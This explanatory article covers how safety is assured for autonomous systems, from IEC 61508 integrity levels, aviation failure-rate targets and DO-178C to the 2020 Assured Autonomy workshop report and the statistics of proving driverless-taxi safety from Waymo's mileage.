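# Assuring autonomous systems in defence, transport, health care and civilian infrastructure

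## What assurance is, and why it has relied on human operators

The assurance of autonomous systems is a branch of safety engineering that deals with machines that act without direct human control, such as driverless taxis, pilotless aircraft, weapons that select their own targets and programs that diagnose disease. Before anyone relies on such a machine, somebody has to show that it is safe enough for the job. Engineers have a good record with older safety-critical machines. At the 2022 accident rate, a person who took a commercial jet every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident, according to figures in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering. Engineers developed the methods behind that record for machines with a trained person at the controls, and removing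 that person causes much of the difficulty in assuring autonomous systems.

### The basic terms

An autonomous system makes and carries out decisions towards a goal without direct human control. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. It reports on a workshop in Manchester with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, in fields from nuclear power to shipping. Automation is a broader and older category. It includes adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its gap to the vehicle in front while the driver steers, watches the road and decides how to respond to a child near the kerb. In a driverless taxi, the machine does all of that. Some cars on sale are between the two, because they steer and brake by themselves but the driver must keep watching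 or take over on request. That driver is the human fallback, the person the designers expect to notice a failure and correct it.

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system has a required property such as safety. Much of the evidence comes from verification, which checks the system against its specification, and validation, which checks the specification against how people will use the system. For example, brakes that stop a car within the specified distance pass verification, but they fail validation if the specification overlooked ice. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a system meets the requirements for use.

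That decision holds only for an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the designers intended the system to work, such as places, weather, traffic, users and patients. A driverless car's domain might be as narrow as dry motorways in daylight. Many autonomous systems also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. A typical example is the neural network that detects pedestrians in a camera image.

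### How engineers set the target

No machine is free of risk, so assurance starts with deciding how much risk to accept. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and they count a system as safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates in that setting. The same aircraft can have a different tolerable risk in military service than in commercial service, and the Wright brothers accepted dangers that no airline passenger would. Two industries can therefore follow the same steps and set different thresholds.

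In *Functional Safety* (2026), Mary Ann Lundteigen, a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the steps with a washing machine. She first asks what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. The hazards are the water and the spinning drum. The hazardous event is someone opening the door while the machine runs, and the consequences range from a wet floor to crushed fingers. Analysts rate the likelihood and severity of each event, often on a grid, and compare the result with a criterion for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, designers add a safety function, such as a lock that holds the door shut until the drum stops.

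The further the existing risk is above the acceptable one, the more reliable the lock must be. Suppose someone tries the door once a year and the lock fails on one attempt in 200. The dangerous event then happens about once in 200 years. If the acceptable rate were once in 2,000 years, the designers would need a lock that fails on only one attempt in 2,000.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts these demands into four safety integrity levels. Committees have derived standards from it for process plants, machinery, nuclear power, cars and railways, so much of industry shares its logic. Level 4 is the strictest. A level 4 safety function that is needed less than once a year must have an average probability of failure from 10⁻⁵ to just under 10⁻⁴, or between one failure in every 100,000 times it is needed and one in every 10,000. For a function that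 works continuously or is needed more often, the range is 10⁻⁹ to just under 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude level 4 because they think nobody can realistically build and operate such a function. Railway signalling depends on level 4 because there are few other ways to reduce the risk.

Civil aviation has its own, similar scheme. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, sets out the version for airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). Engineers list the ways the aircraft's functions can fail and rate each failure condition by its worst effect, which determines how rare it must be.

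| Severity | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly thinner safety margins; the crew copes easily | 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Much thinner margins; heavy crew workload; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be reliable; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less, and never from a single failure |

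The last figure, one in a billion, comes from a rough calculation rather than a measurement of how much risk the public will tolerate. In the 1960s, during work on Concorde, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such faults together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved too laborious, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept the values because aircraft built to them have had an acceptable record in service. It also warns that they are not targets for the accident rate, and that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

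The resemblance between the aviation figure and level 4 of IEC 61508 can be misleading, because the aviation figure applies to a single failure condition, averaged over the flights of a whole aircraft type, while level 4 applies to a single safety function. Neither gives the accident rate of a complete machine, which is usually what the public wants to know about a driverless car.

Engineers cannot test for such a low failure rate directly, since one machine would have to run for about 114,000 years to collect a billion hours. They calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For example, two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the channels fail independently. If both run the same faulty program, they fail together, and the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure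 unless someone can show that they are independent.

Software therefore needs another approach. It does not wear out, but a mistake in it is present from the first flight and can cause a failure whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers could once find such mistakes in a simple device by testing it exhaustively. The FAA notes that for complex or integrated systems this may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the states, or impractical, because of the number of tests. It accepts development assurance instead, which is a disciplined process for finding and correcting errors. For software, the severity of a malfunction then determines how rigorous this process must be, rather than what failure rate is tolerable.

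### From requirement to test: airborne software

The best-known guidance for that work is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. In *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), the FAA accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to meet the rules for aircraft software. The matching text from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *AMC 20-115D* (2017), requires any alternative to achieve an equivalent level of software safety.

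Assurance of stall-warning software, for example, begins outside the software team, with a safety assessment of the aircraft. The assessors identify the worst effect the software could have if it misbehaved and assign the software a level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Systems engineers then specify that the software must warn the pilots before the wing stalls. The software team refines this into high-level requirements. One might be that the alarm must start within a given fraction of a second after the wing's angle to the airflow passes a given value. At Levels A to C, the team must also check low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from.

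Each layer must trace to the one above it, so that a reviewer can start from a high-level requirement and find the system requirement it serves. Tracing reveals requirements that were never implemented and code that no requirement calls for. When developers need a requirement that doesn't trace to one above it, they must pass it to the safety assessors, who judge whether it creates a new danger.

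Testers base their tests on the requirements, not the code. They check that the program does what the requirements demand, withstands abnormal inputs and runs properly on the actual flight computer. At Level A they must also measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015) explains that this analysis is meant to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to find out how to improve them. Code that no test exercised means a missing test, a missing requirement or code without a purpose.

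Many of the checks at the higher levels must also be done by someone who did not develop the item. Rapita Systems, a company that sells verification tools, counts 71 objectives at Level A, 33 of them requiring this independence, and 26 at Level D, five of them requiring it. Level E has no objectives.

*Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a paper from NASA, attempts to write out the argument behind DO-178C. It finds that the argument is one for correctness, in which the finished program will do its job if the system requirements are right and each later layer faithfully refines the one before. Safety is handled through a separate safety assessment. A program can meet all its high-level requirements and still fail in its purpose if those requirements poorly captured what the aircraft needed.

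They also looked for reasons why these objectives should be enough, and often found none in the text. The committee members had largely agreed on the objectives but not on the reasons for them, and they agreed even less on why an objective should apply at one level and not another. Much of the confidence in DO-178C must therefore rest on experience with the kind of software engineers have built under it, and that experience transfers badly to a different kind of machine.

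### Four assumptions that autonomy removes

The classic route to assurance assumes that engineers can write complete requirements, that the environment has known limits, that the approved behaviour stays fixed, and that a trained person will deal with what the designers missed. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a report from a workshop of verification researchers, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) regard the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved and observe that much current practice still copies the methods used for conventional machines.

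The FAA expects developers to confirm that their requirements are complete and correct, which is demanding but feasible for a stall warning. No one can write a complete rule for recognising a pedestrian, which is why developers use machine learning to train a network on examples. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network makes few errors on those examples. A team can still require a certain detection rate and test for it, but it cannot trace any individual number in the network to a requirement, or find the gaps in what the network has learned by inspecting it.

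The National Academies compare a 5 per cent error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, with the failure rates below 10⁻⁹ required in critical subsystems, and conclude that statistical learning alone cannot reach such rates. The two figures are in different units, because one counts errors per photograph and the other counts dangerous failures per hour. A car also has many successive frames in which to detect the same pedestrian. Even so, no plausible conversion would account for a difference of about eight orders of magnitude, so designers have to plan for a perception system that is sometimes wrong.

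This loss comes more from learning than from autonomy itself. Farrell and colleagues describe a domestic robot at the University of Hertfordshire whose high-level behaviour follows explicit rules. Researchers checked these rules using model checking, a mathematical search through the possible states of a model. Such rule-based systems are easier to verify than learned ones, which usually scale better to messy environments but give developers less evidence for assurance.

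A messy world also breaks the assumption that operating conditions have known limits. For an airliner's equipment, the FAA limits the assumed severity of outside conditions (turbulence, lightning, rain and radio interference) to what certification standards and precedent have established. There is no comparable list for a street. The National Academies distinguish "closed worlds", which engineers have fully mapped and modelled, from "open worlds", where new obstacles appear and behave in new ways. More test data helps less than one would hope, because camera images contain so many values that almost every image is very different from every other, and it is hard to determine what the data covers. Learned components are also poor at detecting when an input lies outside their training.

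Designers can recover some of the boundary by restricting the job. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a robot that photographs the inside of a radioactive room. Its developers assume a detailed map of the inspection points, a charging station outside the room and steady radiation levels. This is harder on a railway line, where an inspection robot has to account for trespassers, whom a system with human operators can often manage better. The regulators at the Manchester workshop also wanted evidence that the description of the operating domain is itself complete and correct.

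Fixed behaviour matters because an approval covers a particular design. When a manufacturer modifies a certified aircraft, the FAA wants at least an assessment of how the change affects the original safety analysis. Developers of learned systems would like to change them continually. According to the National Academies, the sensible response to a novel situation is to act cautiously, record the case, add it to the training data and retrain. But retraining can alter behaviour on inputs unrelated to the new case. A developer can freeze the network between approved versions, as many surely will, but known gaps then remain until the next approval.

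Testers cannot try every input, so they assume that a system will treat similar inputs alike. Freezing the system does not make that assumption safe. In one demonstration, a change too small for people to notice made AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, classify a picture of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers have learned to block simple attacks of this kind, but the National Academies still describe successful defence as difficult. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the system will handle similar inputs than it would be for a conventional control system.

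Engineers have had less occasion to examine their reliance on a trained person than their other assumptions. The FAA lets an aircraft manufacturer count on the crew's response to a failure in its safety analysis. The manufacturer must check that the warning appears, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the required action in time. It need not estimate the probability that the crew will get it wrong, because the agency considers such estimates infeasible. If the warning is recognisable and the workload bearable, the manufacturer can assume in its analysis that the crew responds correctly. An airliner can therefore meet the 10⁻⁹ guideline by relying partly on two pilots whose own failure rate is left out of the calculation.

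The severity scale also depends on the crew. A failure can count as minor because the pilots would deal with it easily, and one mark of a hazardous failure is that it overloads them. Without pilots, a fault they would have handled easily may have to move up several severity classes, where the permitted probability is much lower. Something else then has to perform the recovery, and it needs its own requirements, tests and failure rate.

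Keeping a person as a fallback only partly solves this. The National Academies warn that human controllers can lose track of the situation, miss the signs of a developing threat and take the wrong action. The regulators in Manchester also raised reduced awareness, and asked for evidence that operators can intervene. The FAA made its allowance for professional pilots who have procedures for the failure in question, and it would be rash to extend it to a car owner who has had nothing to do for an hour.

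Engineers can also delegate part of the job to a run-time monitor, a simple and thoroughly checked component that watches a more complex one and takes over before the complex one crosses a limit. The robot in the radioactive room has a monitor that its developers verified mathematically. A monitor may well react faster than a person, but it guards only the limits that someone specified in advance, whereas human operators were particularly valuable in cases that nobody had anticipated.

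### The safety case

Developers can argue for safety directly when the ready-made list of objectives no longer fits. They do this in a safety case, a written argument that draws on evidence to justify calling a system safe enough for a particular job under particular conditions. Holloway and Graydon break it down into claims, the evidence for them, the reasoning that connects the two, the context, and unproved assumptions. The committee behind DO-178C did the reasoning once for all developers and recorded little of it, whereas a developer writing a safety case must set out the reasoning for one product, so critics can challenge each step. This suits autonomous systems, because their developers can no longer take the four assumptions for granted and must defend or replace each one in writing. A common definition, from a British defence standard, requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible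 and valid". Holloway and Graydon deliberately omit those words because a document can be a safety case without being any of the three.

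## The 2019 and 2020 workshops that said all sectors face similar barriers

At three US workshops in 2019 and 2020, researchers, officials and engineers discussed how to assure autonomous systems across many industries. The final report, *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), states that sectors including defence, mobility, health care, manufacturing and civilian infrastructure eventually face "similar barriers" to assurance. If so, a method that works for driverless cars may also help with medical software, and governments could fund some of the research once for all sectors.

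### How the workshops came about

Two groups of US government officials asked for the workshops. Both belong to the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their computing research. One group covers robots and autonomous systems. The other, which NITRD created in the 2020 fiscal year by merging two older groups, covers computers networked with physical equipment. The Computing Community Consortium, the part of the Computing Research Association (CRA) that helps researchers plan future work, sponsored the workshops.

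The organisers wanted to explain why trials of autonomous systems were everywhere while widespread use still seemed far off. On the web page for CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop Series*, they blame a lack of scientific foundations and engineering tools. They also blame poor communication, because disciplines and industries did not know how much they had in common.

At the first meeting, in Arlington, Virginia, on 16 and 17 October 2019, participants collected problems. At the second, in Phoenix on 20 and 21 February 2020, they looked for existing research that might solve them. The third took place online on 29 July 2020. According to the agenda in CRA's *Assured Autonomy #3* (2020), participants had about five hours to discuss the draft findings and recommendations, and spent part of that time on autonomy after COVID-19.

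Ufuk Topcu of the University of Texas at Austin led the work with six co-organisers, and they published the report in October 2020. According to Topcu's slides, also titled *Assured Autonomy*, more than 100 people took part, and there were separate panels and expert contributions. The report's attendance list has 75 names. Twelve of the people listed worked for the US Army, Navy or Air Force, five for NASA and one for a hospital.

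### What the report found

The report has thirteen findings, starting with "No good can come from autonomy without proper assurance." Topcu and colleagues argue that poor assurance makes development more expensive, delays adoption and can lead to catastrophe, so it may cancel out the benefits people hoped for. Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues (2020) report in *Panel Summaries and Notes* that some participants at the first workshop feared an "autonomy winter", a slump like those AI research has been through.

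The finding is too strong if taken literally, since an unassured machine might still do some good. The safety panel at the same workshop pointed out that keeping autonomous systems out of use also does harm. Julian Goldman of Massachusetts General Hospital cited an estimate that preventable medical errors kill 210,000 to 440,000 Americans a year, some of whom automation might save. Goldman called the data very soft, but even a much lower figure would be a reason not to wait for perfect evidence.

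The workshops found that autonomous systems are more complex than the machines for which engineers developed existing assurance methods. These systems also work in places without clear boundaries and inherit weaknesses from software that other people wrote. Topcu and colleagues conclude that assurance needs a "major re-think". They add that any argument for safety holds only in its intended context, so developers should state what it does not guarantee and how easily a change in conditions could undermine it.

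The report also treats assurance as a social question. Autonomous systems should aim to extend what people can do, because people will either avoid a machine that behaves unexpectedly or trust it too much. The benefits and harms will fall on different groups. For example, self-driving lorries might enrich shareholders and reduce congestion while putting drivers out of work, without violating anyone's legal rights. Engineers alone therefore cannot decide how much assurance is enough.

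At the first workshop, Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin gave the best example supporting the finding that the work must cross disciplines. A driverless car at a green light is about to pass a bus that hides a pedestrian. A vehicle across the street can see the pedestrian and could share its camera data. Without sharing, Humphreys argued, cars must either drive uncomfortably slowly, perhaps below 25 miles per hour, or crash more often. But sharing lets an attacker send false images, and it exposes pedestrians to more surveillance. Blurring their faces would protect them but make the images harder to authenticate. A team that worked only on safety could easily create security and privacy problems.

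The other findings were that the field needs ways to measure progress, closer links between researchers and regulators, better education and a national research strategy. Topcu and colleagues found no coordinated US programme in 2020. Signe Redfield of the US Naval Research Laboratory had described the consequences at the first workshop. In 2014, a defence working group with no funding of its own identified 26 research challenges in verification, and by 2019 new ones were appearing faster than researchers could solve the old ones.

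The main recommendation is a "network of institutes on autonomy" that would bring the disciplines together and give policymakers and the public objective information. Topcu and colleagues ask research funders to coordinate its creation, and ask NITRD and the CRA to set up a working group to plan it. They give no budget or timetable.

### A circular problem and a proposed cycle

The report describes a "chicken-or-egg dilemma" in certification. Developers cannot deploy a system at scale without proper assurance, but they cannot complete that assurance without deploying it at scale, since some dangerous situations are so rare that only wide use will reveal them. In 2020, for example, the FAA allowed only participants in a pilot programme to make drone deliveries. Topcu and colleagues accept that the agency had good reason for concern, but argue that its limits also stopped researchers from testing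 the safeguards that might have justified wider use. Spacecraft designers have a similar problem because they get few chances to demonstrate anything in space.

Small deployments offer a partial way out of this circle. They expose fewer people to harm, so they need less evidence than large ones, and they produce some of the evidence for the next step. Topcu and colleagues suggest something similar when they say that regulators could help through "calculated risk-taking". The difficulty is deciding how much risk the public should bear while developers gather evidence. Topcu and colleagues ask how safe is safe enough, but do not answer the question.

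Verification depends on assumptions about a system and its surroundings, both of which may change once the system is in use. The report therefore recommends replacing the sequence "design, verify, and deploy" with a cycle in which developers verify provisionally and keep re-checking their assumptions and revising the design.

Suppose a company verifies a delivery robot assuming that nothing on the pavement moves faster than a runner, and then electric scooters become popular. Under the old sequence, the approval might remain in place until there was a collision. Under the proposed cycle, the robot would detect objects moving faster than the assumed limit, and the company would restrict its use or redesign it. The checks would have to run on the robot itself, within its computing, energy and heat limits.

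The cycle makes certification harder because the design keeps changing after approval. One question in the report is when an update should require new certification of the system, its human operators or both. At the first workshop, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the partial answer that with a safety case, a developer need only re-examine the parts of the argument that a change affects. This works well for a new brake or sensor mount, but less well for a retrained neural network, where the effects of a change are hard to confine.

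### What employers wanted graduates to know

The finding on education draws on a survey by Cummings, Morgansen and colleagues, published as *Transforming Aerospace Autonomy Education and Research* (2021). It received 132 responses, about a third each from universities, industry and government. Of the respondents in industry and government, between 80 and 90 per cent saw an urgent need for graduates with a background in autonomy, but only 30 per cent were confident that new recruits were ready for the work.

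Academics ranked machine learning as the most important topic. Employers considered safety, cybersecurity, system integration and certification more pressing, though the report does not rank these four. The two answers may conflict less than they seem to, because a professor might see machine learning as a foundation and certification as something people learn at work. But employers also wanted retraining for their existing staff, which suggests that learning at work was not enough.

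The sample was small and came from aerospace, where certification is routine. Topcu and colleagues think the results probably apply to autonomy in general, and they cite similar conclusions from a joint US-UK workshop. The shortage has lasted in at least one field. According to *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on computing for drones, fewer than a dozen graduate programmes produce engineers who combine expertise in AI, aerospace and security.

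### Eight barriers

Topcu and colleagues do not provide a numbered list of barriers, but eight obstacles recur in their discussion of assurance.

| Barrier | Why it makes assurance hard |
|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | Nobody can check a system against a requirement that nobody has stated precisely. |
| Open environments | The system will meet situations that its designers did not foresee. |
| Learned components | Engineers cannot trace behaviour that comes from training data back to written requirements. |
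| Divided control | People and machines share decisions, and failures can occur when one hands over to the other. |
| Attack | An adversary can cause a failure that would not happen by accident. |
| Change after approval | Updates and retraining alter the system that an authority approved. |
| Evidence that needs deployment | Some evidence comes only from wide use, which itself requires evidence. |
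| Unsettled liability | Developers, operators and users do not know who will be responsible for harm. |

Road traffic shows how hard it is to write clear requirements. A car cannot always obey the traffic rules. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, who worked on autonomous vehicles, showed the first workshop a video from Singapore in which a driverless car had to cross a solid line to get past an illegally parked vehicle. The requirements therefore need an order of priority for cases where the car cannot satisfy all of them. They must also spell out abilities that human learners are assumed to have before a driving test, such as the judgement of a 16-year-old. There was also disagreement about how reliable self-driving cars should be. According to Humphreys, Elon Musk thought they should be twice as reliable as human drivers, Ford 100 times and the chipmaker Intel's Mobileye unit 1,000 times.

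Open environments make it hard to know when testing is complete. Koopman gave the example of an annual convention in Pittsburgh where people dress as furry animals. Pedestrian detectors usually rely on machine learning, and their training data may not include people in such costumes. Koopman also described an image-recognition system that had trouble with bare legs, possibly because its developers had collected their training images in winter.

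The usual measures of test coverage do not reveal such gaps. The safety panel noted that a single test of a neural network can meet the code-coverage requirements of DO-178C, the airborne software guidance, but show almost nothing about whether the network classifies images correctly. A typical network runs the same calculations on every image, so one image exercises all the code, but the mistakes are in the numbers that training produced. According to the report, verification of such components is expected to be statistical, and their designs should limit the harm their errors can do.

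Goldman gave a medical example of divided control, in which a patient has a pump that delivers a painkiller at the press of a button. A relative presses it while the patient sleeps. The monitor raises an alarm, but the nurse has answered many false alarms that day and responds slowly, and the patient dies of an overdose. Goldman's remedy was to monitor two vital signs and have the pump stop automatically when both become abnormal. Here, more automation would make up for a weakness in the human fallback. For road vehicles, the greater concern in the report is the opposite case, in which a machine hands control to a driver who is confused about who is in charge.

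Attackers can reach an autonomous system through its network connection, its sensors, its training data or the ordinary software it runs on. Howard Shrobe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that many cars link the entertainment system to the controls, which makes maintenance easier but lets a flaw in one affect the other. The report regards security as a precondition for assurance. A calculated failure rate means little if someone is trying to cause the failure, and defenders have to protect against every weakness because an attacker needs only one.

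Liability differs from the other barriers because it affects the incentive to collect evidence more than the evidence itself. Topcu and colleagues ask who is responsible when a fully autonomous system causes a loss, or when nobody can tell whether the person or the machine was at fault. They also ask whether protecting manufacturers from lawsuits would reduce the pressure to make vehicles safe. Legal responsibility does not guarantee safety either. Koopman warned that a company may find it cheaper to compensate victims than to fix the defect.

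### How well the report supports its claim

The statement about similar barriers appears in the report's introduction and is not one of its thirteen findings. A nearly identical sentence, without the word "similar", appears on the CRA's page as part of the case for holding a workshop at that time. Similarity between sectors was therefore more a starting assumption than a result. The words "sooner or later" also make the claim hard to refute, since a sector that doesn't face a given barrier now might still face it later.

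The examples cover only some of the sectors. Topcu and colleagues present four use cases, on urban air mobility (such as air taxis), space, smart cities and road mobility, and add a short passage on recycling robots. Defence and health care have no use case. The report describes the selection as "highly biased toward the interests of a subset of the workshop participants". The smart-city case is largely about the pandemic, with drones delivering groceries and thermal cameras screening people for fever, and has little on power, water or rail.

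Defence and medicine both came up at the workshops, and some of the speakers' remarks suggest that sectors differ. CRA's *Assured Autonomy Workshop #1* (2019) lists a panel on defence but none on health. On the defence panel, Redfield compared three kinds of autonomous system. A university's research robot runs for about two hours, changes often and can fail without much harm. An industrial product runs for days or months and never changes, and its mistakes are expensive. A military system runs for hours or months and changes from time to time, and its mistakes can be catastrophic. On this account, changes after approval would be a bigger problem for the armed forces than for industry, although software updates have made the description of industrial products look dated.

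Goldman, the only participant from a hospital, described problems that fit none of the eight barriers well. Only about 5 per cent of medical devices had their clocks set correctly, which made it hard to combine their records, and nobody collected and analysed data on harmful events nationally. Goldman also said that anaesthesia systems already work autonomously within a closed system. Part of medicine may therefore avoid the barrier of open environments or face a milder form of it.

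Topcu and colleagues call the report an invitation and "not a final statement", so it would be unfair to judge it as a comparative study. They expect assurance to look different in each application because the risks differ. Sectors could share a barrier and still need different remedies for it. Earlier work also gives the report some support. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) covered a single industry and listed 14 barriers, including security, cooperation between people and machines, systems that adapt, certification and legal issues. The overlap with the report's barriers may mean that they are general, or it may reflect how many people at the later workshops worked in aerospace.

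The 2014 committee gave research funders more guidance. It chose eight research projects, judged how much each would help with each barrier, and identified four as the most urgent and difficult: the behaviour of adaptive systems, operation without continuous human oversight, simulation, and verification and certification. Topcu and colleagues do not rank their priorities, so their report would give an agency little help in choosing a single project to fund.

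## Driverless taxis: what counting miles can prove

Driverless taxis are a good test of the circular problem Topcu and colleagues described, in which developers must put a system into wide use to complete the evidence that would justify doing so. Cars travel great distances and crash fairly often, and human drivers provide a comparison, so counting miles and crashes should show how safe driverless taxis are. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. That is more than enough to judge the rate of injuries but still slightly too little to judge the rate of deaths.

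### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a developer claims that its cars fail at most once in a million miles, and they then drive some distance without failing. Less reliable cars could do the same by luck, so the distance has to be long enough to make that unlikely. If the chance of failure in any one mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. Testers usually want a distance that a car only slightly worse than claimed would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing without failing. Taking r as the claimed rate and setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives n = −ln(0.05)/r, or about 3/r miles.

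The developer in the example therefore needs three million miles without a failure. Statisticians call the result 95 per cent confidence, meaning that cars worse than claimed would fail such a test at least 95 times in 100. This is not a 95 per cent probability that the claim is true. The formula assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the test routes resemble the roads where the cars will work. ISO 21448, the standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise when nothing has broken, uses the same formula, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Testers who see a failure cannot simply drive on until the figures improve, because every extension gives a bad car another chance to pass.

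*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to American roads. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

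That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars kill nobody during the test. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a failure rate to within 20 per cent and to show that the cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
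| The rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Small improvements are the hardest to prove because chance can easily hide them. If driverless cars cut deaths by 5 per cent, a developer would have to drive its cars 215 billion miles to have a good chance of demonstrating it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars, and recommended other kinds of test, pilot schemes and rules that regulators could revise as they learned more.

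Aircraft software is much harder to prove reliable this way. For the aviation guideline of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, 3/r is three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used a stricter example of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

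Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined a possible shortcut, which is to extrapolate how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The match with the earlier figure is a coincidence.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined how well a record without failures predicts future reliability. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it an even chance of lasting another t hours. To give it an even chance of lasting a billion more hours, the observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. A target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is still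 reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Road safety is easier to test than aviation safety because human drivers set a much lower standard. At 25 miles per hour, their rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times the rate that aviation allows for a single catastrophic failure condition.

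### What Waymo's cars have done

Waymo publishes its record for Phoenix (92 million miles), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). It compares its cars with average human drivers on the same kinds of street and counts every crash regardless of fault.

It calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death over the same distance, and that Waymo's rate was 94.82 per cent lower. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes for human drivers, so Waymo's cars had three. The same calculation gives the other counts in the table.

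| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected crashes | Observed crashes | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Luck cannot plausibly explain the gap, even though three is a small count. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average over this distance is about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below 58. Missing records are a slightly bigger worry, because Waymo takes the severity from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot obtain the report in time. Three overlooked cases would double the count and still leave a reduction of about 90 per cent.

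Waymo includes deaths in the most serious category but does not report them separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate for 2013, human driving over 271.3 million miles would cause about three deaths, and a fleet no safer than that would have a 5 per cent chance of causing none. So even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock required. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 580 million.

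If the cars reduce deaths by 80 per cent, in line with their record on injuries, they would have a 55 per cent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, but an 87 per cent chance of completing 580 million with no more than two. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At its pace in the first half of 2026, it would reach 580 million around the start of 2028, or sooner if the fleet keeps growing.

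The national rate is also a rough benchmark for city taxis. It covers motorways, country roads and motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. It is also based on the number of people killed, whereas Waymo counts vehicles involved. A proper benchmark for city streets could make the required distance longer or shorter.

By carrying passengers, Waymo has driven nearly the distance that RAND considered out of reach before release. Gradual deployment can therefore supply the miles needed to assess safety, but people in Phoenix and San Francisco have shared the streets with cars whose death rate nobody could yet establish.

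### How the human benchmark works

Comparing raw crash counts for Waymo and human drivers would be unfair to Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report even minor contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, whereas human drivers often report nothing. NHTSA estimates that 60 per cent of crashes that only damage property and 32 per cent of those that injure someone are not reported to police. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, which are better recorded.

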